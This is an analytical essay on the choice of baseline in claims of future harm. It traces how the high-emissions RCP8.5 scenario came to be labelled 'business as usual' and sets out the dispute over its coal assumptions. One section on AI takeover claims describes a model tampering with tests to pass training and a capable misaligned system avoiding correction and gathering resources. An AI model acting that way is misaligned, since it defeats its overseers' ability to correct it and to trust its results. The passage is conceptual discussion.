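# The climate "business as usual" dispute and the choice of baseline in claims about AI catastrophe

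## What a baseline is, and why climate and AI arguments need one

A baseline is the future against which someone measures a harm or the benefit of a policy. Warnings about climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) both depend on one, because they often take the form "disaster will follow if we carry on." "Carrying on" could describe a future in which nobody does anything about the danger, one in which existing measures continue but no more are added, or the one people actually expect, in which companies and governments react as the trouble becomes visible. A harm that is close to certain in one of these futures may be unlikely in another.

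Climate researchers have argued for roughly a decade about using RCP8.5, a pathway of very high greenhouse gas emissions, as a baseline. MIT's *Climate Scenarios*, an explainer from June 2026, describes it as a high-end or "worst-case" scenario that some people wrongly labelled "business as usual" and that now looks highly implausible. Some writers on AI make a similar claim, that a takeover by AI systems is the default outcome, which raises the question of whether the climate criticism applies to them too. The philosopher Toby Ord has discussed "business as usual" for both risks, but nobody appears to have published the full comparison, so applying the criticism to AI requires new analysis.

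### Scenario, projection, forecast

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, separates three words that everyday speech treats as one.

A scenario is a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions about, for instance, prices or the pace of new technology. It does not have to be likely, and the IPCC states in its 2022 glossary that scenarios are not predictions.

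A projection is an estimate, usually made with a model, of what would happen under given assumptions, such as how much the world would warm if emissions followed a particular path. The projection isn't wrong just because emissions take a different path.

A projection describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, written for users of its climate data, a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely". The model and its assumptions stay the same, but the curve is now a claim about what will happen, so events can show it to be wrong.

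The IPCC defines a baseline broadly, as any fixed point from which people measure change. It can be the present day or a "future baseline", which is a projected future that leaves out the factor under study. In studies of climate policy, that factor is the policy, and there is more than one way to leave it out.

### Four futures that people confuse

Road deaths illustrate the differences. About 36,000 people died on American roads in 2019, down from more than 52,000 in 1970, according to *Traffic Safety* by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. NHTSA separately estimated that its vehicle safety standards, which introduced features such as seat belts, air bags and better brakes, prevented about 40,000 deaths in 2019. Adding the two figures gives roughly 76,000 deaths that year without the standards, more than double the actual number.

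Someone in 1968, the year of the first standard, might have asked how many people would die on the roads in 2019 "if we carry on".

One answer uses a no-policy baseline, a future in which nobody acts against the risk. The 76,000 figure is only partly a no-policy estimate, because its baseline removes the federal vehicle standards but keeps every other safety measure. Leon Robertson, an injury epidemiologist, removed federal and state policies together, including the enforcement of seat belt and drunk driving laws. According to the reporter Christopher Jensen, Robertson concluded that yearly deaths would probably have reached the hundreds of thousands, and that the policies had prevented about 5.8 million deaths between 1968 and 2015. NHTSA estimates that its own standards prevented a little over 860,000 deaths over a slightly longer period. Robertson credits more kinds of measure, so the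 choice of baseline does not explain the whole gap. Still, "no policy" can evidently describe different worlds, so anyone who uses the phrase has to list which policies it removes.

A current-policies baseline is a future in which the measures already in force continue and governments add none. For the questioner in 1968, that means the first standard stays in force, no others follow, and nobody ever requires air bags. The death toll is presumably between 36,000 and 76,000. This is the natural baseline for a legislator, because the difference between it and a future with a new law is what the law would achieve.

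The expected path is the future that someone thinks most likely after accounting for probable responses, meaning whatever companies, researchers and governments do to reduce a risk as it becomes visible. Our questioner would have to guess that regulators will write more rules and that manufacturers will find better designs. Drivers' behaviour matters too, because seat belts only protect people who wear them, and NHTSA puts seat belt use at 91%, up from 66% thirty years earlier. An expected path is therefore a forecast made on a particular date, and it can be wrong. The real number turned out to be 36,000, but that does not show that a sensible person in 1968 would have expected it.

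A worst case is a future that someone chooses because it is severe, to test what could happen. For example, a hospital might rehearse for a forty-car pile-up in fog. The rehearsal is worth doing even though such pile-ups are rare, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast.

Current policies and the expected path are probably the easiest pair to confuse, since "what we are doing now" sounds like "what will happen". In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026) describes a new "medium" scenario that extends the climate policies governments had officially implemented as of 2025, ignoring pledges and targets without legislation behind them. Governments are unlikely to leave policy unchanged until 2100, and the scenario's designers warn against treating it as the most likely future. It is a benchmark for measuring the effects of stronger or weaker policy.

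"Business as usual" blurs all of this, because researchers have used it for three of the four futures:

- In *Evaluating multiple emission pathways for fixed cumulative carbon dioxide emissions*, the business-as-usual scenario contains no policies at all to control greenhouse gases. That is a no-policy baseline.
- In *Development of a greenhouse gas*, a modelling study for South Korea, it means that the emission policies of 2010 stay unchanged until 2030. That is a current-policies baseline.
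- *Projecting potential distribution of Eucryptorrhynchus scrobiculatus Motschulsky and E. brandti (Harold)*, a study of where two species of weevil could live in a warmer climate, treats RCP8.5 as business as usual "and perhaps the most likely". That is an expected path.

The IPCC's own terminology has sometimes been ambiguous. *Glossary B*, which reproduces definitions from the IPCC's fifth assessment, defines a baseline scenario as one that includes policies already in force, legislated or planned. The same entry says that people use the term interchangeably with "no policy scenario", which ought to mean something else. It adds that "business as usual" has fallen out of favour because it is hard to know what usual business would be over a century. By 2022 the IPCC had clarified that a reference scenario may assume either no climate policies or a specified set of them, and that the author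 has to state which.

### From emissions to damage

A claim about future climate harm is a chain with three links, and the baseline normally enters at the first.

The first link is emissions. A standard piece of bookkeeping, the Kaya identity, breaks them into four factors:

emissions = population × output per person × energy per unit of output × carbon per unit of energy

Every scenario is in effect a set of assumptions about these four numbers. If solar power becomes cheap, the last one falls, with or without a climate policy. If a modeller assumes a large and growing population that burns more and more coal, their product becomes very large.

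The second link is the warming that the emissions cause. Greenhouse gases collect in the atmosphere and change the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it. Scientists call this change radiative forcing and measure it in watts per square metre; the 8.5 in RCP8.5 is a forcing level for the year 2100, not a temperature. A climate model then converts forcing into a range of temperatures, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate reacts. Hausfather ran the medium scenario, which adds about 2,800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, through 841 versions of a simple climate model. The middle result was 2.9°C of warming in 2100 compared with the late nineteenth century, and 90% of the results fell between 2.2°C and 3.9°C. For the "high" scenario, with about 3,800 billion tonnes, the middle result was 3.3°C and the range was 2.6°C to 4.4°C.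 The two ranges mostly overlap, so severe warming can come from extreme emissions, or from medium emissions if the climate reacts more strongly than expected.

The third link, from warming to damage, is the weakest. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, put the loss at 3.1% of world output for 3°C of warming and 7.0% for 4.5°C. Both figures fit a simple rule, in which damage grows with the square of the warming:

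damage (% of output) ≈ 0.345 × (warming in °C)²

Warming that is one and a half times as large therefore does two and a quarter times the damage, so if a baseline overstates warming, it overstates the damage in money by a larger percentage. The rule rests on a good deal of judgement. Of the 3.1%, 1.6 points come from a survey of published studies, 1 point comes from a study of tipping points, and the last half point is an allowance for whatever those two missed. Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the curve only up to 4°C and consider it poorly suited to higher temperatures, so their 7.0% is an extrapolation.

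### Who produces the numbers

Different groups look after different links, and news reports often mix them up.

The emissions pathways come from integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link an economy to an energy system and usually to a simple climate. The modeller supplies assumptions about population, growth, technology costs and climate policy, and the model calculates energy use, land use and emissions for each decade. A second family of these models has less detail about the economy but includes damage from climate change, so that users can weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the harm avoided. DICE, the model that Barrage and Nordhaus use, belongs to this second family. Its baseline assumes current policies, which they estimate control about 5% of emissions, equivalent to a carbon price of about $6 a tonne.

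The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), an initiative of the World Climate Research Programme, handles the second link. It asks dozens of modelling centres to run the same experiments with the same inputs so that their results can be compared. A branch of it, ScenarioMIP, chooses the emissions scenarios. Full climate models take a lot of computing power, so the list has to be short, and the current one has seven scenarios. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), who designed it, assign no probabilities to the scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is more than negligible, and they expect the highest and lowest to be less likely than those in between. They also leave climate damage out of the scenarios' own economies so that other researchers can add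 it afterwards. This simplification matters most in the hottest scenarios, where real damage would be largest.

Work passes slowly from one group to the next. In the previous round, according to Van Vuuren and colleagues, getting from emissions data to finished climate runs took from 2015 to 2020, and studies of the impacts could only start after that. By then several of the "future" years had already happened, so a baseline can be out of date before most of its users start working with it.

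The IPCC comes last and runs no models. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and it assesses published research for its 195 member governments every five to seven years. In May 2026, President Donald Trump declared that the UN's top climate committee had admitted RCP8.5 was wrong. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) pointed out that the IPCC had neither developed the pathway nor published any such admission. The IPCC said in a statement that month that it does not own the scenarios it assesses.

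### The claim about AI

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals other than the ones its developers or users intended. Developers train modern systems by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, instead of programming in goals directly. Misalignment can arise because a system can score well in training for the wrong reason. For example, a system rewarded whenever the software it writes passes a test may learn to tamper with the test. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. The worry is that misalignment could lead to a takeover, because a very capable system with the wrong goal would have reason to avoid correction and gather resources, both of which would help it reach almost any goal. For a takeover to happen, the system would also have to be capable enough to carry it out, and people would have to fail to stop it.

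Several authors call takeover the default outcome, meaning that it will happen unless someone does something specific. The baseline depends on what that something is. If takeover will happen unless somebody works on the problem, the claim has a no-policy baseline, and a person could accept it without much worry because people are already working on the problem. If takeover will happen unless developers go beyond their present safety methods, the claim is about current policies. An author may also make the stronger claim that takeover is likely even after the probable response, which is a forecast about the expected path. These three claims need different evidence. If governments hired ten thousand more safety researchers tomorrow, the forecast might have to change, but the no-policy claim would not.

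## How RCP8.5 was built and how it came to be called business as usual

RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", a path for the amounts of greenhouse gases in the air over this century. The four RCPs came out of an attempt to speed up the hand-over from one research group to the next. The previous set of scenarios started from storylines about population, trade and technology. Work on their emissions began in 1997 and lasted about three years, according to *The next generation of scenarios for climate change research and assessment*, a 2010 article in *Nature* by Moss, Edmonds and colleagues. The IPCC assessed the first climate results in 2001, but a fuller set was not ready until its 2007 report. By then climate modellers had newer models, so the report had to set new climate results beside impact studies that used older results.

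### Pathways first, storylines later

In 2006 the IPCC decided not to commission another set of scenarios and left the job to researchers. Its next major report was due in 2013, and climate modellers needed their inputs by 2010, according to *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019). That left too little time to write new storylines first, so the researchers decided to pick a few levels of heating for 2100, give the climate modellers a pathway to each, and then work out what kinds of society could lead there.

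A climate model takes in gases, airborne particles and land use, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whether a rich country or a poor one emitted it. Gavin (2026) explains in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, that modellers treat the reasons behind a pathway as secondary. They need a low pathway, a high one and something in the middle. Moss, Babiker and colleagues noted in *Towards New Scenarios for Analysis of Emissions, Climate Change, Impacts and Response*, the report of an IPCC expert meeting, that climate modellers had the resources for full runs of only two to four pathways in the time available.

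The plan had five steps:

1. The IPCC asked for pathways that covered the full range of published scenarios, with and without climate policy.
2. The researchers settled on an even number, because people who see an odd number of scenarios tend to take the middle one as the best estimate. They also wanted the pathways far enough apart for climate models to give distinguishable results.
3. They went through 324 published scenarios. Only 32 met the criteria and came with data in the right format.
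4. After the expert meeting in September 2007 and an open review, they chose one existing scenario for each of four levels of radiative forcing in 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre. Each came from a different modelling team.
5. While climate modellers ran those four, energy modellers would write a new, common set of social and economic storylines. The two lines of work would then merge.

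Researchers published the storylines, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), in 2017, about five years late. The IPCC's fifth assessment had already come out without them in 2013 and 2014. Moss and colleagues had warned in the meeting report that the new approach was "untested".

In the meantime, climate researchers had four levels of heating and no shared account of how the world would reach any of them. The most persistent critics of what followed have been Roger Pielke Jr., of the University of Colorado Boulder, and Justin Ritchie, of the University of British Columbia. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) write that the IPCC saved time by abandoning any commitment to judging whether the pathways were plausible or probable. They are right about probability but go too far on plausibility, because the selection rules required each pathway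 to describe a plausible and internally consistent future, and each had a storyline from the team that first published it. But the four teams had written their storylines separately, for their own purposes and with different assumptions, and nobody had designed them to be compared.

The SSPs showed that very different societies can produce the same level of forcing. Modellers could reach 8.5 watts from only one of the five new storylines, and the resulting scenario, SSP5-8.5, became the successor to RCP8.5. RCP8.5 has a huge and fairly poor population, while in SSP5-8.5 population peaks around 2050 and then falls, and economies grow very fast. The heating in 2100 is about the same in both, but a farmer in SSP5-8.5 has far more money to spend on irrigation or on moving somewhere cooler.

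### What went into RCP8.5

A team at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria built the pathway, and Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) set out its assumptions in *RCP 8.5*. The team started from the institute's 2007 revision of A2, a storyline the IPCC had published in 2000. A2 describes a divided world in which regions try to be self-sufficient and trade little energy or technology, and poor countries catch up slowly.

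| Assumption or result | RCP8.5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Population in 2100 | 12 billion | about twice the population in 2000 |
| Income per person in 2100 | about $20,000 (in 2005 dollars) | considerably below the median of published scenarios |
| Fall in energy used per unit of output | 0.5% a year | about 1% a year from 1940 to 2000 |
| Energy demand in 2100 | almost three times the level in 2000 | about double in the other three RCPs |
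| Greenhouse gas emissions in 2100 | equivalent to about 120 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | about three times the level in 2000 |
| Climate policy | none | some in each of the other three RCPs |

Small differences in the assumed rate of efficiency improvement compound over time. After a century of improvement at 0.5% a year, producing a given amount of goods takes about 61% of the energy it took at the start, compared with about 37% at the historical rate of 1% a year. An otherwise identical world that improved at the historical rate would therefore need roughly 40% less energy in 2100.

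Most of the energy in RCP8.5 comes from fossil fuels because of the assumed costs. The team's energy model selects the cheapest mix that meets demand. In this storyline, the cost of renewable energy falls by less than 10% each time capacity doubles, conventional oil becomes scarce, and oil and gas prices roughly double by mid-century. Regions that want to be self-sufficient burn domestic fuels. The model therefore shifts toward coal, some of which is converted into liquid fuel, although nuclear power and biomass supply much of the electricity after 2050.

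Sources disagree about how much coal use grows in RCP8.5. Riahi and colleagues give an almost tenfold increase by 2100. *On the death of RCP8.5*, a May 2026 retrospective by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, gives a fivefold increase, along with a tripling of carbon dioxide emissions. The two sources probably use different starting years. Coal use rose quickly in the 2000s, so the same amount of coal in 2100 is a smaller multiple of recent use than of use in 2000. Both figures imply an enormous amount of coal, and critics later questioned whether the world has that much to dig up.

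RCP8.5 is a baseline without climate policy, but it does include air pollution policy. Because many countries already had rules on air quality, Riahi and colleagues assumed that governments would carry out their existing and planned air pollution laws up to 2030 and tighten them later as people grew richer. Sulphur dioxide emissions therefore fall by about a quarter between 2000 and 2030, while carbon dioxide emissions keep climbing. The road safety estimate in the previous section also leaves out only one kind of policy.

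### A high case among many

The designers of the RCPs chose RCP8.5 to represent the top of the range. Moss and colleagues placed its emissions at the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. About 40 published scenarios reached a similar level of forcing, so it was not an outlier.

Detlef van Vuuren, who led the paper introducing the four pathways, explained to Hausfather why such scenarios are a minority. Emissions get that high only when several assumptions all raise them, such as a fast-growing population and heavy use of coal. Many more combinations lead to 6 or 7 watts, because a high value for one factor tends to be paired with a medium or low value for another.

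The 90th-percentile ranking shows that RCP8.5 was high compared with other modellers' scenarios, not that it had a one-in-ten chance of happening. Modellers publish scenarios for many reasons, sometimes to test a policy against a hard case, so published scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures. The designers of RCP8.5 attached no likelihood to it or to any of the other pathways.

### How the label spread

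The phrase "business as usual" predates RCP8.5. The IPCC's first set of scenarios, in 1990, had one business-as-usual future and three with climate policies. Its Special Report on Emissions Scenarios, published in 2000, contained only futures without climate policy and said that singling out one as business as usual was "neither desirable nor possible". Readers had to look at several scenarios to see what might happen without climate policy.

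The RCPs mixed scenarios with and without climate policy. Only RCP8.5 came from a model run without it. RCP6.0 ended at a level of forcing that many no-policy scenarios also reached, and its designers said it could pass for a medium baseline, but the team that produced it had used measures to cut emissions to reach that level.

Keywan Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 "a high-emission business as usual scenario". In context, this means that it is near the top of a group of several no-policy futures, but without the words "a high-emission" it sounds like the only one. Riahi told Hausfather in 2019 that he wished he had been clearer.

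Researchers who studied the effects of climate change also had few scenarios to choose from. An ecologist who wanted to know how much forest would survive if governments did nothing about emissions needed results from climate models, and RCP8.5 was the only one of the four scenarios that described a world without climate policy. The obvious design was to compare it with RCP4.5 or RCP2.6, treated as the world with policy, and attribute the difference to policy.

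Moss and colleagues had warned in 2010 that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the other three pathways, because its assumptions about society and technology were different. The other teams had deliberately used middling assumptions about population and income, so part of the gap between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 comes from RCP4.5 having fewer people. Riahi and colleagues made a proper comparison by keeping the 12 billion people and the rest of the RCP8.5 storyline, then adding limits on emissions. Ending the century at 6.0 watts required avoiding about 40% of the storyline's carbon dioxide emissions, while reaching 4.5 watts required avoiding about 60% and reaching 2.6 required avoiding 87%. Those figures measure the effect of policy, at least within that storyline.

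The label appeared in different kinds of writing. *Risky Business*, a 2014 report on the cost of climate change to the American economy, called RCP8.5 "the closest to a business-as-usual trajectory", a line that Heins quotes with disapproval in *Climate Cooking*. The word "closest" leaves room for an imperfect fit. The weevil study in the previous section went further and treated the no-policy baseline as an expected path. In 2021 Chris Field, who had co-chaired the impacts part of the IPCC's fifth assessment, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, were still defending the phrase. RCP8.5 "has long been described as a 'business-as-usual' pathway", they wrote in a reply to Pielke and Ritchie, which Heins reproduces in *How Groupthink, Misinformation, And Lack Of Self-Correction Undermined Climate Science*. Pielke and Ritchie compare the route from journal article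 to press release to news story to a game of telephone, in which the technical caveats disappear.

The IPCC's role in promoting the label is disputed. Pielke, in *How Climate Change Became Apocalyptic*, compares two of its charts. In the chart from the 2007 expert meeting, emissions in no-policy scenarios ranged from about 20 to 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100, so RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5 could stand for a low, a medium and a high baseline. In the fifth assessment, the no-policy range started at about 50 billion tonnes, and RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 had become policy scenarios, which left RCP8.5 as the only baseline. Pielke does not know why this changed, but he suspects the rules for admitting scenarios to the IPCC's database were the cause.

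Pielke and Ritchie make the stronger claim that the IPCC labelled RCP8.5 as the single business-as-usual case. But the IPCC noted in the glossary of its fifth assessment that the phrase had fallen out of favour, and Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, recalls that the IPCC had suggested dropping it in its then-latest report. These accounts can both be true, because the IPCC could discourage the phrase in its glossary and still publish a chart with only one no-policy pathway, which most readers probably spent longer on.

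Nobody knows exactly how many papers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", but Hausfather puts the number in the "hundreds". Pielke and Ritchie counted papers that used the scenario, whether or not they applied the label. Their Google Scholar search found almost 7,200 that used RCP8.5 between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021, or about 95 a week, and nearly 1,500 that used SSP5-8.5.

The larger number includes every use of the pathway, even the unobjectionable ones. Ice sheet modellers, for instance, ran RCP8.5 alongside RCP2.6 to bracket the possibilities, which didn't require them to believe RCP8.5 was likely. This is why Gavin calls counting mentions "dumb and lazy". The search puts an upper limit of about 7,200 on the number of papers from those seventeen months that mislabelled RCP8.5, and the true number may be far lower.

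### Why nobody stopped it

Hausfather and colleagues partly blamed the mislabelling on a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. One of those colleagues, Glen Peters, research director at the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, had said in 2019 that only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers on either side understood why the pathways and storylines existed. Gavin's remark that climate modellers cared little about storylines fits this account. The warning had appeared in *Nature*, but it was one sentence in a long technical article, and an ecologist downloading temperature data had no particular reason to read it.

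Pielke and Ritchie think the larger failure was institutional, and they compare it to a case in cancer research. Almost 900 published studies of a supposed breast cancer cell line had used skin cancer cells, and nearly 250 of them appeared after other scientists had conclusively identified the mistake in 2007. Pielke and Ritchie argue that climate research likewise failed to correct itself, and they call the misuse of scenarios one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity so far. One reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Scenarios and Reality* called this "wildly off base".

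Pielke and Ritchie (2020), in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, explain the misuse in milder terms than they use to describe it. They list five causes, including the competing demands of researchers in different fields and the technicality of the subject, both of which are communication problems. They also point to the role of the IPCC, which in their view had moved from reviewing research to coordinating it. The IPCC had expected common scenarios to make the literature more uniform and so easier to assess, but Pielke points out that uniformity also let a single mistake spread through the whole field. He has seen no evidence of deliberate exaggeration and thinks it unlikely.

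Poor communication seems enough to explain how the error began. It is less convincing as a reason the error lasted for a decade, since the designers had published warnings in 2010 and 2011. The institutional account helps more here. Replacement storylines arrived years late, and researchers had reason to keep using RCP8.5 because it made their results comparable with older ones.

The comparison with cancer research is too harsh, however. A study that used RCP8.5 still shows what could happen at that level of heating, and a more accurate label would fix much of the problem, whereas a study of the wrong cells reveals nothing about breast cancer. The Google Scholar search also cannot show that scientists ignored the corrections, because it counts both papers that called RCP8.5 business as usual and papers that used it as a high case. A yearly count of only the papers that used the label, before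 and after Riahi and van Vuuren spoke up in 2019, would be much better evidence.

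## The case against the label and the defence of it

An exact count of the papers that called RCP8.5 "business as usual" would not show whether they were wrong to do so. RCP8.5 could be a fair no-policy baseline and still be a very poor forecast. Between 2017 and 2022, its critics mostly attacked it as a forecast, while its defenders mostly replied that it was a no-policy baseline or a useful planning tool, so the two sides were sometimes arguing about different things.

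### The return to coal

Before he wrote with Pielke, Justin Ritchie had challenged the growth in coal use that RCP8.5 depends on. In *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) examined 200 scenarios without climate policy from the IPCC's fifth assessment. Coal use per person grew for an extended period in 98% of them, and in the most extreme it rose by 640% by 2100. Historically, coal use per person had stayed roughly level since the 1920s, and even China's enormous expansion in the 2000s raised the world average only from about 18 gigajoules a year to 21.

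Ritchie and Dowlatabadi used the name "return to coal" for the assumption that growing energy demand has to mean more and more coal per person. That might happen, but it would break with nearly a century of history, so "business as usual" is a strange name for it.

The models' assumptions about coal come from a theory of fossil fuel supply that an energy researcher named Rogner published in 1997. Reserves are deposits that companies have explored and can extract at a profit, while resources include everything thought to be in the ground. Rogner noticed that reserves seldom run down, because companies keep finding new deposits or learning to extract old ones that used to be too expensive. He therefore argued that modellers looking a century ahead should treat all known resources as future reserves.

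Rogner collected estimates of all the oil, gas and coal in the ground, taking the highest plausible figure where estimates differed. He assumed that experience would make extraction 1% cheaper every year, so that a barrel costing $40 to extract would cost about $24 fifty years later. He then priced every deposit as if all the future savings had already been made. As Ritchie and Dowlatabadi point out, a model that uses these prices directly can show coal being burned early in the century at a cost that depends on technology from much later. Some models avoid this by recalculating costs as the simulation proceeds.

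Little evidence supports the 1% figure for coal. Rogner himself warned that it could be much too high or too low, and it implied that coal mining would improve several times faster than it had in the past. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi compared the theory with data and found that it explained the running costs of oil and gas production since the 1970s fairly well, but not what had happened to coal.

The way companies measure reserves biases the models further towards coal. An oil company has no reason to survey oil it won't pump for half a century, so known oil reserves usually cover 30 to 50 years of production. Coal reserves have regularly covered 100 to 900 years. In a model that treats both figures as complete inventories, oil becomes scarce around mid-century while coal stays abundant. If this explains the return to coal, the scenarios should swing from oil to coal at about the time the information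 on oil runs out. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found swings around 2030 and 2050, as they expected, but concede that the timing could also reflect a predicted rise in the cost of oil.

It is also unclear whether so much usable coal exists. BloombergQuint's *Misleading Coal Estimates May Have Skewed Climate Projections* (2017) explained that the estimates behind the scenarios counted all the coal geologists had identified, not just the recoverable part. More recent studies estimate that 8,000 to 25,500 exajoules are recoverable. The world produced about 150 exajoules in 2016, and the median no-policy scenario reaches 500 a year in 2100. If production rose in a straight line between those two levels, the world would use about 27,000 exajoules, more than the highest of those estimates. A scenario at the 80th percentile would use about 38,000. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi describe RCP8.5 as the most extreme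 version of the assumption.

One reply is that how much coal is "recoverable" depends on prices and technology. Fracking turned much inaccessible oil and gas into reserves within a few years, and something similar could happen to coal, or oil and gas could replace coal in the scenario. But RCP8.5 already includes unconventional oil and gas, from sources such as shale and oil sands, equivalent to 180 million barrels of oil a day throughout the century. That is about twice total world oil production in 2016, which was 92 million barrels a day, and it leaves little room for more oil and gas to replace the missing coal.

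Energy modellers had made this mistake before. In the 1970s, the institute that later built RCP8.5 used an earlier version of the same model to project world energy use. Its projections overestimated coal and underestimated oil. In the higher projection, the world would be making 30 million barrels of liquid fuel a day from coal by 2030. In 2017 coal supplied far less than 1% of the world's liquid fuel. An American study from the same period overestimated recent coal use per person fivefold, even in a scenario designed to emphasise solar power.

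Capellán-Pérez and colleagues put the chance of reaching RCP8.5 at 12%, giving equal weight to coal estimates published between 1913 and 2008. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that dropping the outdated estimates would reduce the chance to virtually zero. Their evidence that the coal in RCP8.5 was implausible is strong, but "virtually zero" is harder to accept because it requires recent estimates of recoverable coal to hold for the rest of the century.

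*The Battle for Climate Science and Policy Past and Why It Matters*, published by the American think tank AEI, says climate researchers should have changed course when this 2017 paper appeared. That is a lot to expect from one article in an energy journal that few ecologists would have read. But the article was reason enough to check the coal assumption before calling the result business as usual.

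### Three degrees or five

Hausfather and Peters brought the criticism to a much wider audience in January 2020 with a comment in *Nature*, "Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading". They focused more on how much coal people were burning than on how much was in the ground. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research group that reviewed the exchange, summarises their evidence. Global coal use appeared to have peaked, whereas RCP8.5 had it growing fivefold by 2100. International Energy Agency (IEA) scenarios based on governments' policies and targets also showed much lower emissions up to 2040 than RCP8.5 did.

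Hausfather and Peters estimated that current policies would warm the world by about 3°C by the end of the century, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They rated its successor, SSP5-8.5, "highly unlikely". They also rated an average no-policy scenario, with about 4°C of warming, as unlikely, because governments would have to reverse some existing policies. RCP8.5 was therefore hotter than both the expected path and a typical world without climate policy.

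Hausfather and Peters argued that realistic baselines would lead to better policy. Presenting RCP8.5 as probable could make people give up, and it could make climate action look more expensive than it is. A government that wants to hold warming to 2°C has to eliminate far more emissions if the baseline assumes five times as much coal. Researchers who compare only a best and a worst case also tell policymakers little about the outcomes in between, which are the most likely. Hausfather and Peters wanted scenario developers to attach at least rough probabilities, since users who are given none will make up their own.

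Gavin wrote that if the only result was that people stopped using the term, that was "fine with me, but just not very substantive". This understates the change, at least for studies that treat the difference between RCP8.5 and a lower pathway as the benefit of climate policy. Those studies would need a different comparison as well as a different word.

### Fifteen years of emissions

The most direct challenge to Hausfather and Peters came in August 2020, when Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy published *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They compared total human carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 with each of the four RCPs. RCP8.5 was the closest, within 1% of the real figure. They also described it as the best match up to mid-century under existing and announced policies.

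To look ahead, they started with two IEA scenarios. One kept current policies in place, and the other added the policies that governments had said they intended to adopt. Because the IEA covers only fossil fuels burned for energy, Schwalm and his co-authors had to fill in the rest. They set industrial emissions at 10% of the total. For land use, which includes clearing forests, they fitted a straight line to emissions from 2005 to 2019 and extended it. (They labelled the current-policies scenario "business as usual", so a paper defending a no-policy pathway used the phrase for a different kind of baseline.)

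| Period | Closest pathway for cumulative carbon dioxide, according to Schwalm and colleagues |
|---|---|
| 2005–2020 | RCP8.5, within 1% |
| 2005–2030 | RCP8.5, under both IEA scenarios |
| 2005–2050 | between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 |

"Best match" overstates the result for 2050. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, Schwalm and colleagues preferred RCP8.5 at that date partly as a precaution, because the IEA figures leave out carbon that warming itself could release, for instance from soils. Such releases would raise the total.

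Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on land use. Land-use emissions are very uncertain, and Schwalm and colleagues had assumed that these emissions would keep rising, while they fall in all the RCPs. Hausfather and Peters found that, under different land-use assumptions, both IEA scenarios were closer to RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 in 2030 as well as in 2050.

A pathway's total emissions can match the real total even when its parts do not. To use invented numbers, a pathway might have 100 units of fossil emissions and 10 from land use, while the real world emits 95 and 15. Both total 110, so the pathway looks exactly right although its fossil emissions are too high. Something like this seems to have happened. Most high-emissions scenarios, including RCP8.5, overestimated fossil emissions between 2005 and 2017, mainly because income per person grew more slowly than the modellers had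 assumed, according to research described in Eos' *The Debate over the United Nations Energy Emissions Projections*.

Schwalm and colleagues answered that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air matters most, and that RCP8.5 was also the closest match on that measure. They added that land-use emissions had repeatedly failed to peak when forecasters said they would. This is a good reply for planning a sea wall or a reservoir for 2040, because a tonne of carbon dioxide from a burnt forest warms the planet as much as a tonne from a power station. It is much weaker for 2100, because staying on RCP8.5 for the rest of the century would require an enormous increase in fossil fuel use, and past deforestation is no evidence that this will happen.

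Cumulative emissions also respond very slowly to changes in behaviour. Schwalm and colleagues calculated that keeping the pandemic restrictions until the end of 2020 would reduce the total since 2005 by less than 1%, according to *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* from the Woodwell Climate Research Center, where Schwalm and Duffy both worked. The researchers took this small reduction as a sign that their finding was robust. But if a partial shutdown of the world economy barely changes the total, a gradual turn away from coal would take many years to have a visible effect.

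Even for the near term, the choice of pathway makes less difference than the argument implies, because the climates in the different scenarios differ little until around mid-century. A planner looking twenty years ahead would get similar answers from RCP4.5. Schwalm and colleagues had a fair point that important decisions have short horizons, and that assuming emissions cuts that never took place would understate the danger. But their conclusion that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it" is stronger than this evidence supports.

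Schwalm and colleagues also argued more generally that scenarios are planning tools without probabilities, so nobody can call one misleading by comparing it with unknown future emissions. That defence fails once an author uses "business as usual" to mean where the world is heading, because the scenario then becomes a forecast. Schwalm and colleagues also made judgements about what is likely when they relied on IEA projections and called RCP8.5's emissions in 2100 "highly plausible".

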